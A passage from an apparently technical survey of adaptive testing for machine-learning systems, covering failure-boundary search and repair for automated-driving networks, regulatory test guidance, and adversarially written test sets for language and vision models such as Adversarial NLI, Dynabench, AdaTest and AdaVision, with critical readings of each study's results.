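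$$P(f(\theta) \geq \gamma) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(\theta)-\gamma}{\sigma(\theta)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. GUARD labels a scenario a pass if this probability is at least $\alpha$, a fail if the probability of failing is at least $\alpha$, and unknown otherwise. Raising $\alpha$ makes the labels more reliable but leaves more scenarios unknown.

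GUARD chooses its first tests by uncertainty alone and the rest by the Straddle rule, and regularly refits the kernel to the results. Tu and colleagues tried it on ten driving scenarios, such as a car cutting in or a merge from a ramp, with five parameters each. Each trial had a budget of 1,000 tests, and a pass meant staying at least 1 m from everything else. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, the results were:

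| Method | Scenarios labelled pass or fail | Failures labelled fail | Pass labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four settings per parameter | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| HiddenGems, which looks for the boundary among fixed bins | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| GUARD's model with a rule that seeks the worst failures | 91.5% | 52.4% | 6.0% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD is clearly better than the methods that divide the space into bins. In five dimensions, four settings per parameter make 1,024 bins, and each bin is so large that a single test gives little information about the rest of it. With one or two parameters, the bins can be small and the older methods work well.

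The third row of the table weakens the case for testing near the boundary. The method in that row uses the same Gaussian process but selects tests to find the most severe failures, and its results are only slightly worse. Most of GUARD's advantage over the grid therefore comes from the model rather than the rule for selecting tests. Tu and colleagues suggest that the two rules gave similar results because the failing regions were small, so even severe failures were close to a boundary.

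The resulting safety map is still rough. On the reported averages, GUARD labelled about 59% of failing scenarios as fails and about 25% as passes, and left about 16% unknown. The comparison may also overstate GUARD's performance. To avoid running a simulator for every trial, the team ran each scenario on a fine grid in advance and interpolated linearly between grid points. This removes any pocket of failures narrower than the grid spacing, and a smooth model is most likely to miss these failures. In five dimensions, a pocket that spans a tenth of each parameter's range fills only 1 in 100,000 of the space, so 1,000 random tests would probably miss it too.

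GUARD can also compare two versions of the same software. When the team made the driving planner more aggressive, the share of the parameter space labelled as failing rose from 18.5% to 24.0%. These percentages don't measure how often the planner would fail in traffic. The map also showed where the old version passed and the new one failed, so an engineer can pick a test from that region to investigate.

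### Fitting a test library to one car

A map can also make it faster to estimate a failure rate. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2019) proposed building a library of critical scenarios before a test begins. They rank scenarios by multiplying how often each one occurs in traffic by how likely it is to cause a crash. The car under test isn't available at that stage, so they use a standard driver model in its place, and the library is wrong wherever the two behave differently.

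Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, correct the library with results from the car itself. Let $f(x)$ be the car's probability of crashing in scenario $x$ minus the stand-in's. A Gaussian process estimates this difference from the tests run so far, and the next test is roughly the one with the highest value of

$$\frac{P(x)^2}{q(x)}\left(\tilde{f}(x)^2 + \sigma(x)^2\right)$$

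Here $P(x)$ is how often the scenario occurs in traffic, $q(x)$ is how often the current library would select it, and $\tilde{f}$ and $\sigma$ are the estimated difference and its uncertainty. A scenario is therefore worth testing if it is common in traffic, it is rare in the library, and the stand-in is or may be badly wrong about it.

An ordinary Gaussian process did poorly here because it is smooth and blurs sudden jumps. If both the car and the stand-in either always crash in a given scenario or never do, $f$ can only be 0, 1 or −1, and it jumps between these values at a boundary. The team therefore used one Gaussian process to estimate the probability that the stand-in was wrong, then estimated the size of the error separately for the scenarios where it was wrong and those where it was right. This handles the jumps much better, but it still needs a test on each side of a boundary to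 detect it.

The method was tested on a simulated car as another vehicle cut in front of it, with only the gap and the difference in speed varied. The car first ran 50 tests, about half of them from outside the library, and then 50 that the method chose one at a time. With the corrected library, 21 more tests were enough to estimate the crash rate to within 20%, for a total of 121. Reaching the same precision took 2,090 tests with the uncorrected library and 190,000 with scenarios sampled as often as they occur on the road. Over 100 repetitions, the method needed 121 tests on average and always fewer than 2,090.

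The result is consistent, but the problem was very small. The two parameters gave only 3,420 possible scenarios, so a tester could have run every one and calculated the crash rate exactly. The method needed 28 times fewer tests than that. Feng and colleagues also chose a stand-in that was clearly different from the car, to make the correction easy to see, and there would have been less to gain from correcting a better stand-in. They say extending the method to scenarios with many parameters remains an open problem.

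### When the surrogate is wrong

Testing only where a surrogate predicts failure corrects its false alarms but not the failures it misses. Suppose the surrogate for the braking car is a worse car that fails whenever the pedestrian steps out within 30 m, but lacks the real car's pocket of failures at 50 m. A generator that relies on this surrogate runs tests only below 30 m. The real car stops in the tests between 23.4 and 30 m, and these results correct the surrogate's predictions there. After enough tests, every scenario the surrogate marks as a failure is a real one. But with no results from beyond 30 m, it still misses the pocket, which accounts for three quarters of the failures in traffic.

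The 2025 study by Yang and colleagues, in which a neural network predicts failures and is retrained during the test, shows the same effect in larger systems. The tasks were simulated robots chasing a target, robots moving to landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged robot walking over obstacles. The team varied the share of tests drawn at random from normal use and ran 150,000 tests in each case. They then checked the network on a separate set of 200,000 results. The share of failures that it recognized was:

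| Random share of tests | Chasing | Moving to landmarks | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any retraining | 56% | 37% | 41% |
| None | 10% | 40% | 4% |
| 20% | 24% | 51% | 27% |
| 50% | 42% | 67% | 45% |

With no random tests, retraining made the network far worse at recognizing failures in two of the three tasks. A tester might not notice, because more of the network's warnings would be correct. In the chasing task, the share of correct warnings rose from 6% to 35%. Drawing half the tests at random gave better coverage, but the share then rose only to 15%. Yang and colleagues recommend drawing 20% of the tests at random for this form of the method, but even then the network recognized fewer failures than before retraining in the chasing and walking tasks.

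They describe their method as Bayesian optimization, but their rule for choosing tests uses only the network's predicted probability of failure, not the uncertainty in that prediction. When the network predicts that a scenario is safe, the rule can't distinguish a prediction supported by earlier tests from one made without relevant data. Exploration therefore depends entirely on the random tests.

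The study also tests a second mode for small budgets, which combines three networks trained on different stand-ins and uses test results to adjust how much weight each one gets. This mode learns only three weights, so it needs less data than retraining a whole network. The team measured average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a network ranks failures above passes. After 10,000 tests on the landmark task, the combination reached 0.541 and the retrained network reached 0.213.

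This comparison provides little evidence about what happens when every surrogate is wrong, because the team had trained one of the three networks on the system under test. That network scored 0.668 by itself. The combination already scored 0.468 with equal weights, before any learning from the test. The experiment shows that the method can identify a good surrogate among poor ones, but a tester with a new system would rarely have a good one.

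Random tests also let a tester check a surrogate. If 2,000 of 10,000 tests of the braking car come from normal traffic, about 80 of them will fail, and about 60 of those failures will be in the pocket that the surrogate missed. The tester would see that the surrogate had predicted only a quarter of the failures. For a system that fails once in a million runs, the same 2,000 tests would almost certainly contain no failures, so they wouldn't show whether the surrogate had missed any.

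## Repairing the system and testing it again, since 2018

After a tester finds failures, engineers try to repair the system, and the tester then has to start the search again on the repaired version. A single failing run is rarely enough to guide a repair, so the tester first has to reproduce the failure, work out which conditions are necessary for it, and find how wide a range of conditions produces it.

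### From one failing run to a description of the fault

A failure may not recur when the tester runs the same test again. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) reports that small timing differences can give a simulated car slightly different camera images on each run. The paper's tool, GenBo, reruns each new boundary pair three times and keeps the pair if, in at least two of those runs, the car stays on the road from one starting state and leaves the road from the other. After the search, GenBo runs each stored pair ten more times and drops it only if the difference never appears.

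The tester also needs the results of these reruns later to judge the repair. If an unrepaired car fails in 30% of runs of a scenario, it will pass three reruns in a row about a third of the time, but ten in a row only about 3% of the time.

The next step is to remove the conditions that aren't needed to cause the failure. Suppose the braking car hits a pedestrian who steps out at 51 m, in a scenario that also has rain, dusk, a bend, a parked van, an oncoming lorry, a cyclist, a second pedestrian and a dark coat. The tester removes four of these eight conditions and reruns the scenario. If the car still fails, those four were unnecessary, and the tester removes two more, then one, then the last, rerunning the scenario each time. Four runs can show that the distance alone is enough. If the car passes after a removal, the tester puts those conditions back and tries smaller groups. Programmers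 call the automated version of this *delta debugging*. The tester must check that each shorter scenario still produces the same failure. Moving the pedestrian to 20 m, for example, also causes a collision, but only because the car has no room to stop.

Testers then run variants of the failed test at nearby distances to find the range in which failures occur, and repeat them at other speeds to help find the cause. If the failures stay at the same distance, the handover between two sensors is a plausible explanation. If the distance changes with the car's speed, that suggests a cause that depends on time. *VERIFAI* (2019), a testing toolkit, offers two kinds of search for these follow-up tests. Its passive methods ignore earlier results and suit finding a varied set of failures, while its active methods efficiently find more failures like those already found.

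### Turning failures into training images

Repairing a neural network usually means training it further. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) retrained squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around cars in road scenes, on images it had got wrong. An image generator pasted one to three cars onto a photograph of a road and varied 14 settings, including the background, the cars' positions, the brightness and the contrast. Because the generator placed the cars, it could label every image automatically.

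The team scored each image by precision, the share of the network's boxes that matched a real car, and recall, the share of real cars that it found. An image counted as a failure if either was below 0.75, so missing one car was enough. The program rendered an image, ran the network on it, and kept the image if the network failed. It also recorded the settings of each failing image in an *error table*, with columns for features such as the car model, the surroundings and the brightness. The table serves both to explain the failures and to choose the next images. (AdaTest, which the next section covers, alternates testing and repair in a similar way for language models.)

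For features with no natural order, such as car models, Dreossi and colleagues look for combinations that recur. One combination appeared in 13 of 500 failures: a forest road with a white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing the camera. They conclude that the network doesn't detect white cars driving away on forest roads. The evidence for this is weak, because 13 is under 3% of the failures and they don't report how often the same combination appeared in images the network got right.

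For ordered features such as brightness, the analysis finds the direction in which the failures vary most. Dreossi and colleagues explain that a feature with a large value in this direction matters little, because the network fails regardless of that feature. But they interpret large values for a car's sideways position, the brightness and the contrast as signs that the network is sensitive to these features. In a later experiment, they interpret similar values as signs that the features matter little. Comparing failing images with passing ones would avoid this confusion.

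The error table still helped to find failures. Restricting the generator to the settings identified in the table produced 329 failures in 10,000 tries, compared with 103 for random sampling. However, a Halton sequence, which spreads tests evenly without using earlier results, produced 287, so most of the improvement over random sampling did not require feedback.

The team began with a network trained on 1,500 generated images. On 750 ordinary test images, its precision and recall were both about 0.98. They then retrained it with different additions and tested each version on a mixture of failing images that they had kept out of training:

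| Added to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.641 | 0.763 |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing images | 0.699 | 0.814 |
| 750 failures found by random sampling | 0.770 | 0.882 |
| 750 failures found with a Halton sequence | 0.798 | 0.883 |
| 750 failures found by the cross-entropy method | 0.784 | 0.787 |
| 250 images generated from the error table | 0.766 | 0.881 |

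Failing images clearly helped more than altered copies of old images. 250 images from the error table did about as well as 750 failures from random sampling. The cross-entropy method, which concentrates on the kinds of failure it has already found, raised recall by only about two percentage points. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the Halton sequence's better results to the variety of its images.

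The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing images the network failed on, because those images all contained new scenes and the altered copies didn't. A fairer comparison would have added 750 new images regardless of whether the network failed on them.

### Retraining on the edge of control

GenBo takes drives that went well and changes the car's position, speed and orientation to find failures. It leaves the track as it is, whereas most test generators for cars change the road or the traffic, which is expensive on a real test track. GenBo was tested on Dave-2, a network that steers from camera images, in a simulator where the car has to stay in its lane.

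GenBo starts from a drive by an autopilot that knows the whole track. It picks one state from that drive and creates a second within 0.4 m, 3 km/h and 7.2 degrees of it. If Dave-2 can drive for 12.5 seconds from both states, GenBo makes them harder in up to three steps, by moving the car further from the centre of the lane, speeding it up or turning it further from the direction of the road. It then uses binary search to find the step at which one state leads to success and the other to failure. In one pair, the car stayed on the road at about 24 km/h but ran off it at about 27 km/h from the same place and heading.

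To repair the network, GenBo puts the autopilot in each failing state and lets it drive for 5 seconds. If the autopilot also leaves the lane, GenBo discards the state, because the failure may have been unavoidable. Otherwise, GenBo uses the autopilot's steering as the right answer for each camera image. Biagiola and Tonella added these images to the original set of about 5,000 and retrained the network from scratch. For the fully trained network, a search found 5.9 pairs on average, which would add at most about 600 images.

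They tested the result on eight other tracks, with 100 runs on each. They also compared GenBo with a simpler evolutionary search that changes one state at a time. These are the average percentages of successful runs for the fully trained network:

| Track | Before retraining | After retraining with GenBo | After retraining with the simpler search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training track | 100 | 100 | 100 |
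| Its mirror image | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Track 3 | 56 | 72 | 0.1 |
| Track 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Track 5 | 70 | 93 | 57 |
| Track 6 | 1 | 16 | 5 |
| Track 7 | 23 | 78 | 40 |
| Track 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Track 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average without the training track | 18.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 |

The revised paper reports an average success rate up to 3 times the original. Its detailed results show 1.7 times for this network and 3.7 times for one from slightly earlier in training, whose success rate rose from 8.8% to 32.8%. The first version claimed up to 16 times, but that figure comes from Track 6 alone, where success rose from 1% to 16% and the car still failed in most runs.

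The average rose from 19% to 32%, which is useful, but four of the eight tracks remained almost impossible, including the mirror image of the training track. The comparison also didn't include a version retrained on the same number of extra autopilot images from ordinary states, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using the boundary and how much came from adding data.

### Testing the repaired version

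Rerunning the tests that a system failed can show that a repair did not work, but passing them is weak evidence that it did. Biagiola and Tonella tested networks from several stages of the same training run. The fully trained network stayed on the road in 98% of runs that started from states where the earliest network had failed. It would have seemed almost faultless if tested only on those old failures, but new searches found an average of about six more pairs each.

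Dreossi and colleagues saw the same thing when they repeated their repair. In each round, they searched the latest network for failures, added half of the failing images to the training set and kept the other half for testing. They tried adding different numbers of images and took the best network into the next round. The table gives the precision of the best network after each round on the test images from all the rounds so far:

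| Network | Failures of the original network | Failures after one retraining | Failures after two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | | |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 0.59 | |
| Retrained twice | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Retrained three times | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Each retraining improved the network on the failures it targeted and on similar images outside the training set. But a new search then found images that the repaired network handled badly.

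The first round of searching for failures took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. Because the team drew the images at random, the rising times suggest that failures became much rarer among the images that the generator could make. The experiment didn't use real photographs, so it doesn't show whether failures became rarer among those too. The scores for newly found failures fell from 0.70 to 0.59 to 0.53, but this doesn't mean that the network was getting worse, because a search that keeps only failing images will always produce a set with a low score.

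A repair can also undo an earlier one. After the third retraining, the best network did slightly worse on the first two sets of failures than it had before. The other three networks from that round did much worse on the first set, with precisions between 0.71 and 0.75, although the earlier failing images were still in the training data. The ordinary test set did not reveal this, because every network's precision on it stayed between 0.98 and 1.

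Retraining on the results of the simpler search in Biagiola and Tonella's comparison reduced success on Track 3 from 56% to 0.1%, while success on the training track stayed at 100%. The average over the eight other tracks rose slightly, so it would have hidden the damage too. The search found only about seven pairs in nine runs, so each retrained network probably gained only about 100 images. So few images seem unlikely to have taught the network something harmful about Track 3 in particular. Training from scratch on slightly different data may produce a network that drives differently on roads it has never seen. In either case, a tester has to treat a retrained network as a new system rather than assume that retraining only removed a fault.

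A repaired system therefore needs both a fresh search and a set of held-out tests that the engineers did not use for the repair. Suppose they retrain the braking car, and it now stops when the pedestrian steps out at 50, 51 or 52 m but has started to fail between 55 and 57 m. The car passes all the old tests. A fresh search over the whole range can find the new failures, but the engineers can't tell from the number of failures it finds whether the car is safer overall.

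A tester can answer that question by drawing held-out tests from normal traffic and running the same tests on both versions. With 400 such tests, the original car would fail about 16, and a car without the second pocket would fail about 4. However, 400 tests would probably miss a new fault that affects one encounter in 10,000, which a good search might find. Once engineers have used a failure from the held-out set to guide a repair, passing that test is no longer independent evidence, and the tester needs a new test.

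### Building tests from crashes on the road

Some failures appear only after people start using a system. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) turns crash reports on automated vehicles into simulated tests. The reports come from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. They combine a written account of the crash with fixed categories such as road type and each vehicle's movement.

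Of 2,295 crashes, 1,911 had a readable account. From these, Parashar and Fan kept the 235 in which both vehicles were going straight, turning left or turning right, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. They sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups by category and by the wording of the accounts, and built one scenario from each group. This gives rare crashes a place in a small set of tests, even though in 104 of the 235 crashes both vehicles were going straight through an intersection outside a work zone.

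The language model GPT-5.2 first rewrites the account, leaving out irrelevant details and anything the simulator can't reproduce. It then turns the new account into settings such as speeds, distances and the type of road. After a simulated run, it uses the result to adjust the settings so that the vehicles come closer together in the next test. The system under test was a standard driver model in a simulator, not the software involved in the original crash.

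Seventeen of the 20 scenarios matched the categories of the original crashes. The car crashed in the first drafts of four scenarios. In 14 of the other 16, one round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap between the vehicles, in one highway scenario from 2.1 m to 0.1 m. In a traffic circle scenario, the adjustment made the test easier, and the gap grew from 3.6 m to 8.0 m.

All four early crashes happened in scenarios with work zones, and Parashar and Fan report that the car often hit traffic cones. Only 9 of the 235 crash reports involved a work zone, so a test set that followed the frequencies in the reports might have missed this weakness. One of the four work zones was included by mistake; the original crash had none. The test was still useful, but the mistake shows that these scenarios are new tests inspired by crashes rather than reconstructions of them. The language model also replaces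 crashes in which the other driver was at fault, and invents an account when the report contains no useful detail.

A larger limitation is that the method can use only what its simulator can represent. Nearly nine in ten of the crashes with a readable account were excluded because they involved movements it could not represent, such as reversing. Failures in the field are most valuable when they reveal something the testers had not thought of, but an existing simulator is least likely to support those failures.

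### What official guidance asks for

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers who follow it must show that the remaining risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. Rerunning old failures covers only known scenarios, so developers also need tests that search for unknown ones.

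The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific about test data. It covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests of how well they work in realistic conditions. The manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the data used for training or earlier testing, and testers may not show this set to the developers. The set should represent real operations but also include unfamiliar examples, and it should grow over time.

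The manual also requires test teams to record the problems they find and use them in planning later tests. When developers retrain a model, the test plan must identify the regression tests needed to check that the system can still do what it did before. Programme managers must decide in advance what will trigger new tests once a system is in service. Haugh and colleagues had argued in 2018 that a system that keeps learning in service needs periodic regression tests, along with predictions of how its behaviour might change.

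These rules would catch many of the problems in the experiments above, but they leave the choice of search method to the testers. The manual names fuzzing, differential testing and combinatorial testing as examples of suitable techniques. The Department of Defense gives more practical advice in its guidebooks, such as the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development. The policies may soon change, because as of March 2026 the department planned to revise its policies on testing weapon systems by the end of the year, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

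The 2024 manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as squeezeDet and Dave-2 did. It excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so its requirements don't yet apply to language models.

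## People writing tests against the current model, since 2019

Most language tasks have no automatic oracle, so people have to judge the answers, and researchers have often asked them to write the tests too. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) organized this test writing into repeated rounds.

Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Paid online workers received a passage and one of these three labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. After each attempt they saw the probability the model had given to each label and could try again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.

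One passage describes a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby field. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model answered "neither".

Two other people then checked each statement that the model got wrong. If they disagreed, a third person decided. The team discarded the statement if the checkers still didn't agree with the writer. After each round, the team trained a new model on the collected statements and older data, and the workers wrote new statements to make that model fail. Each round's test set contained only confirmed errors.

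| Round | Model attacked | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average attempts to an error | Average time to an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 s |
| 2 | Several copies of RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3, all passages | RoBERTa, retrained | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | RoBERTa, retrained | 14.8% | 6.9% | 7.4 | 337 s |

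The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, so they should be compared with the last row. On Wikipedia passages, the confirmed error rate fell from 18.3% to 6.9%. Most of the fall came between rounds 1 and 2, when the team also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, so it isn't clear how much the new training examples contributed. From round 2 to round 3, with the same kind of model, the rate fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%.

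The checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only about half in later rounds, so without them, about half of the "failures" in the later test sets would have been doubtful.

Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 54% to 74% on the first test set, from 24% to 49% on the second and from 22% to 44% on the third. Guessing would give 33%. Its accuracy on SNLI, an older test set for the same task, was about 93% both before and after the training.

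### Four tasks on one platform

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, extended the procedure to other tasks on a public website. Their first results were:

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2% |
| Answering questions about a passage | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7% |
| Classifying text as positive, negative or neutral | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0% |
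| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9% |

Kiela and colleagues warn against comparing these rates across tasks, because the models and the interfaces differed. The rate for inference also can't be compared with the one in the earlier table. It covers mostly the same examples for which Nie and colleagues report 9.5%, so the two groups must have counted attempts differently. As with other tests designed to find failures, these rates don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

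For hate speech, trained analysts wrote the tests instead of crowd workers. For about half of their entries in the last three rounds, they also wrote a second version, making the smallest change that would reverse the correct answer. These pairs resemble the boundary pairs that Mullins and colleagues collected for underwater vehicles, except that here the correct answer changes, whether or not the model's answer does. *Dynatask* (2022) added a software library for setting up more tasks on the platform.

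### Whether such test sets are fair

Suppose two models each get 10 of the same 100 questions wrong, with no errors in common. On a test set made from the first model's errors, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although they were equally accurate on the original 100.

For instance, Nie and colleagues trained versions of both BERT and RoBERTa on the new examples after round 1. RoBERTa scored higher on two ordinary test sets, 93% to 91% on one and 91% to 86% on the other. On the round 2 test set, BERT scored 33%, which is no better than guessing, but RoBERTa scored only 19% because the workers had written that set to defeat it.

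Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that writing tests to attack one model gives researchers a bad incentive. A new model can top the ranking by making different errors from the attacked model, even if it makes no fewer. They also point out that anything the attacked model does well tends to disappear from the test set. A new model could then lose one of those abilities without scoring lower. Testing a repaired system only on its old failures has the same weakness.

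Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on rankings. Most of their experiments used a related method, in which a program removes the questions that are easy for a chosen model from an existing test set. They did this with 18 models on four tasks. On one inference test set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The order of the models depended on which model was used for filtering. Except for the weakest models, which already ranked too low to fall far, a model dropped several places when the team ranked it on questions filtered with that model.

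Some of this instability is unavoidable. On a harder test set, scores cluster near chance, so a few questions can change the ranking. There is also much less evidence about tests that people write. RoBERTa scored well below chance on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, while most other models scored near chance. But the study included only two of the attacked models, and Phang and colleagues decline to draw a strong conclusion from them.

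Kiela and colleagues accept that a test set can depend too heavily on the model attacked. They propose attacking several models with different designs at once, and scoring new models on every round so far and on good fixed test sets. Several copies of one design don't seem to be enough, since RoBERTa's 19% came from a round in which workers faced randomly chosen copies of RoBERTa. The team therefore used two different designs for the fourth round of the inference task. They admit that nothing can guarantee fairness to models that don't exist yet. Scores from different rounds also aren't comparable, so in *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) have researchers upload their models to a platform that runs them all on the same tests.

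The objection is serious for ranking models but hardly matters to a developer who wants to find and repair one model's failures, because tests that fit the model closely help with that. Bowman and Dahl suggest a fairer way to use human attackers for rankings, through competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each system. The attacks on each model are then designed for that model, but someone has to pay for new attacks on every model.

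### A language model proposes and a person selects

On Dynabench, a person has to think of every test. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) gave most of that work to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. In their tool, AdaTest, a test is an input with an expectation. For example, a sentiment classifier must not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. Each test gets a failure score, such as the classifier's confidence in the wrong label.

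AdaTest gives GPT-3 a list of seven stored tests on one topic, and GPT-3 continues the list with new tests, typically 25 to 150 per round. AdaTest runs the new tests on the system under test and shows a person those with the highest failure scores. The person accepts the valid ones and sorts them by topic into folders and subfolders. The accepted tests can then appear in the next list.

AdaTest chooses the seven tests to balance exploitation and exploration. It favours tests with high failure scores and places the highest last, where they influence GPT-3 most. To avoid repetition, it adds random noise to the scores, gives each test a 25% chance of being penalized, and marks down tests similar to those it has already chosen. It also avoids tests from subfolders, because the person has already explored those.

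Ribeiro and Lundberg describe several rounds of testing Microsoft's commercial sentiment classifier on a topic named "Sensitive". The topic began with tests from an earlier study that had found no failures of the kind described here. In the first round, GPT-3 suggested "I am a racial minority", which the classifier wrongly labelled as negative. It also suggested "I am tired of being silenced", which the user ignored because it is negative. The user sorted the valid suggestions into two subtopics, race and immigration. The immigration tests were only borderline failures, so the user opened that subtopic and asked for more. GPT-3 then suggested "I am an undocumented new hire", among others, and the user added it. After a few rounds, the tree of tests also had subtopics for homelessness, disability and surviving illness, with failures such as "I am a cancer survivor".

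The immigration folder was then useful for testing other companies' classifiers. Google's classifier passed every test in it, but one round of new suggestions showed that it labelled "I am an immigrant myself" as negative. Amazon's classifier passed the enlarged folder, but another round of suggestions found failures in that classifier too.

In another session, one user moved towards a failure over four successive tests. All four sentences were negative, but the classifier's confidence that they were positive rose from 0 for "This is not good" to 0.28 for a complaint about pizza that opened with "I didn't think", 0.6 for a similar complaint about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

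### Where "5 to 10 times" comes from

The claim that AdaTest makes people 5 to 10 times more effective at finding bugs comes from two user studies that counted failures per minute. In the first, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an older language model. They had 8 minutes for each topic and started from four tests that passed. With AdaTest they found about five times as many failures as with CheckList, a tool in which people write test templates by hand. Ribeiro and Lundberg gave the two tools matching interfaces, randomized their order, and removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. A user found fewer failures with AdaTest in only one case, and the difference was a single test.

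The tenfold figure comes from an experiment in which 24 people without technical training looked for acceptable political statements that a commercial moderation system labelled as toxic. On each topic, they spent 5 minutes with an improved version of the Dynabench interface and then 10 minutes with AdaTest, so they had already practised on the topic when they started using AdaTest. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold improvement.

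Both figures count failing tests, not distinct faults, and AdaTest is especially good at producing variations on a failure it has already found. The studies also don't separate the benefit of feedback from the benefit of having GPT-3 write the sentences, which would save people a lot of typing even if the model saw no test results.

### Repairing the model with the new tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg also retrained models on the tests and then searched again. After they retrained a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on the failures in the "Sensitive" topic, it stopped labelling neutral statements about immigration as negative. But it then labelled nearly every statement about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". They found this in a new search and corrected both errors by retraining the model again on the old and new tests.

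For a controlled experiment, they used this classifier and another that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They chose six topics on which each model failed often. For each topic, they either took 50 examples from CheckList's templates or repeated the AdaTest cycle until new failures became hard to find. This took about three or four rounds and produced 42 to 56 tests per topic on average. The accuracies after training on all six topics were:

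| Test set | Original model | CheckList examples | AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching questions, ordinary | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Matching questions, with scrambled word order | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, from Dynabench | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

AdaTest improved results on both harder test sets and made them slightly worse on the ordinary ones, though 53.8% is still only slightly better than chance. It usually fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any, while the CheckList examples often made the model fail on topics it had passed before. For instance, a model trained to match "How do I become more patient" with "How do I become less irritable" also began to match "more British" with "less American". AdaTest found this shortcut in the next round of testing.

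Models trained only on tests from AdaTest's first round also tended to get worse on other topics, which is the best evidence that repeating the rounds helps. GPT-3 wrote the first-round tests too, so varied sentences alone weren't enough to prevent this.

Microsoft also describes a product team that had spent three months on a model for finding tasks in meeting notes. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.66, and four hours with AdaTest raised it to 0.77. The team had already used GPT-3 to generate training data, so access to a language model doesn't explain the gain. But the team knew the model's weaknesses far better than it had three months earlier, and nobody tried four more hours of the old method for comparison.

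### The same tool with the feedback switched off

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports a better test of what feedback contributes. Its tool, AdaVision, tests networks that classify images, find objects or write captions. A user describes a topic in words, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching pictures from a collection of 5 billion. It uses CLIP, a network that turns text and images into lists of numbers, so that a description and a matching picture get similar lists. The user then marks some of the results as passes, failures or off-topic.

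The next search combines the description with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures. If $q_t$ is the list for the description and $q_i$ is a weighted average of the lists for the pictures, AdaVision searches near

$$q = \frac{q_i \sin((1-\lambda)\alpha) + q_t \sin(\lambda\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two lists and $\lambda$ is a random number from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the search uses only the words, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the pictures. A user who marks a few failures on snow-covered stop signs will therefore tend to see more signs in snow. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks move likely failures to the top, and GPT-3 suggests new topics based on those that produced many failures.

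Gao and colleagues had 40 people with graduate training in machine learning or a related field do two sessions in random order, one with AdaVision and one with a version without feedback, which searched by words alone. Each session lasted 15 to 20 minutes and covered a different subject. People found close to twice as many failures with feedback. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations for classification, 0.88 for object detection and 0.97 for captions. Twelve of the 40 found at least two separate topics with frequent failures with feedback, compared with one without it.

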